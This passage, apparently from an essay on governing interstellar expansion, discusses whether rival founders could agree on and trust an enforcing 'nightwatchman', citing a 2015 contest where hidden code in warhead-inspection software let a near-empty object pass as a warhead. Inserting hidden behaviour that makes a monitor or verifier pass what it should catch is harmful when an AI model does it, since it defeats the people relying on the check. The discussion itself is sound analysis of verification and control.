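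With many founders, everyone has to agree before the first fast probe leaves, and anyone who launches during the negotiations gets a head start. If 20 groups could launch and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 36 per cent. A locust has little reason to agree. The others could still stop a defector by force during the crucial era, when their newer ships could overtake an older one.

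The founders would also have to trust a nightwatchman that their rivals had helped to design. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide cheating code in software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless but changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, says the trick might have failed if the program had been written in a language that allows formal proofs of what a program does, but adds that founders could still misunderstand what they had proved.

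Some group would also have to make every founder accept a nightwatchman. A group strong enough to do that would be close to a singleton, with all the dangers of one, but it would only have to control launches from the solar system until every founder's probes had left with a nightwatchman on board.
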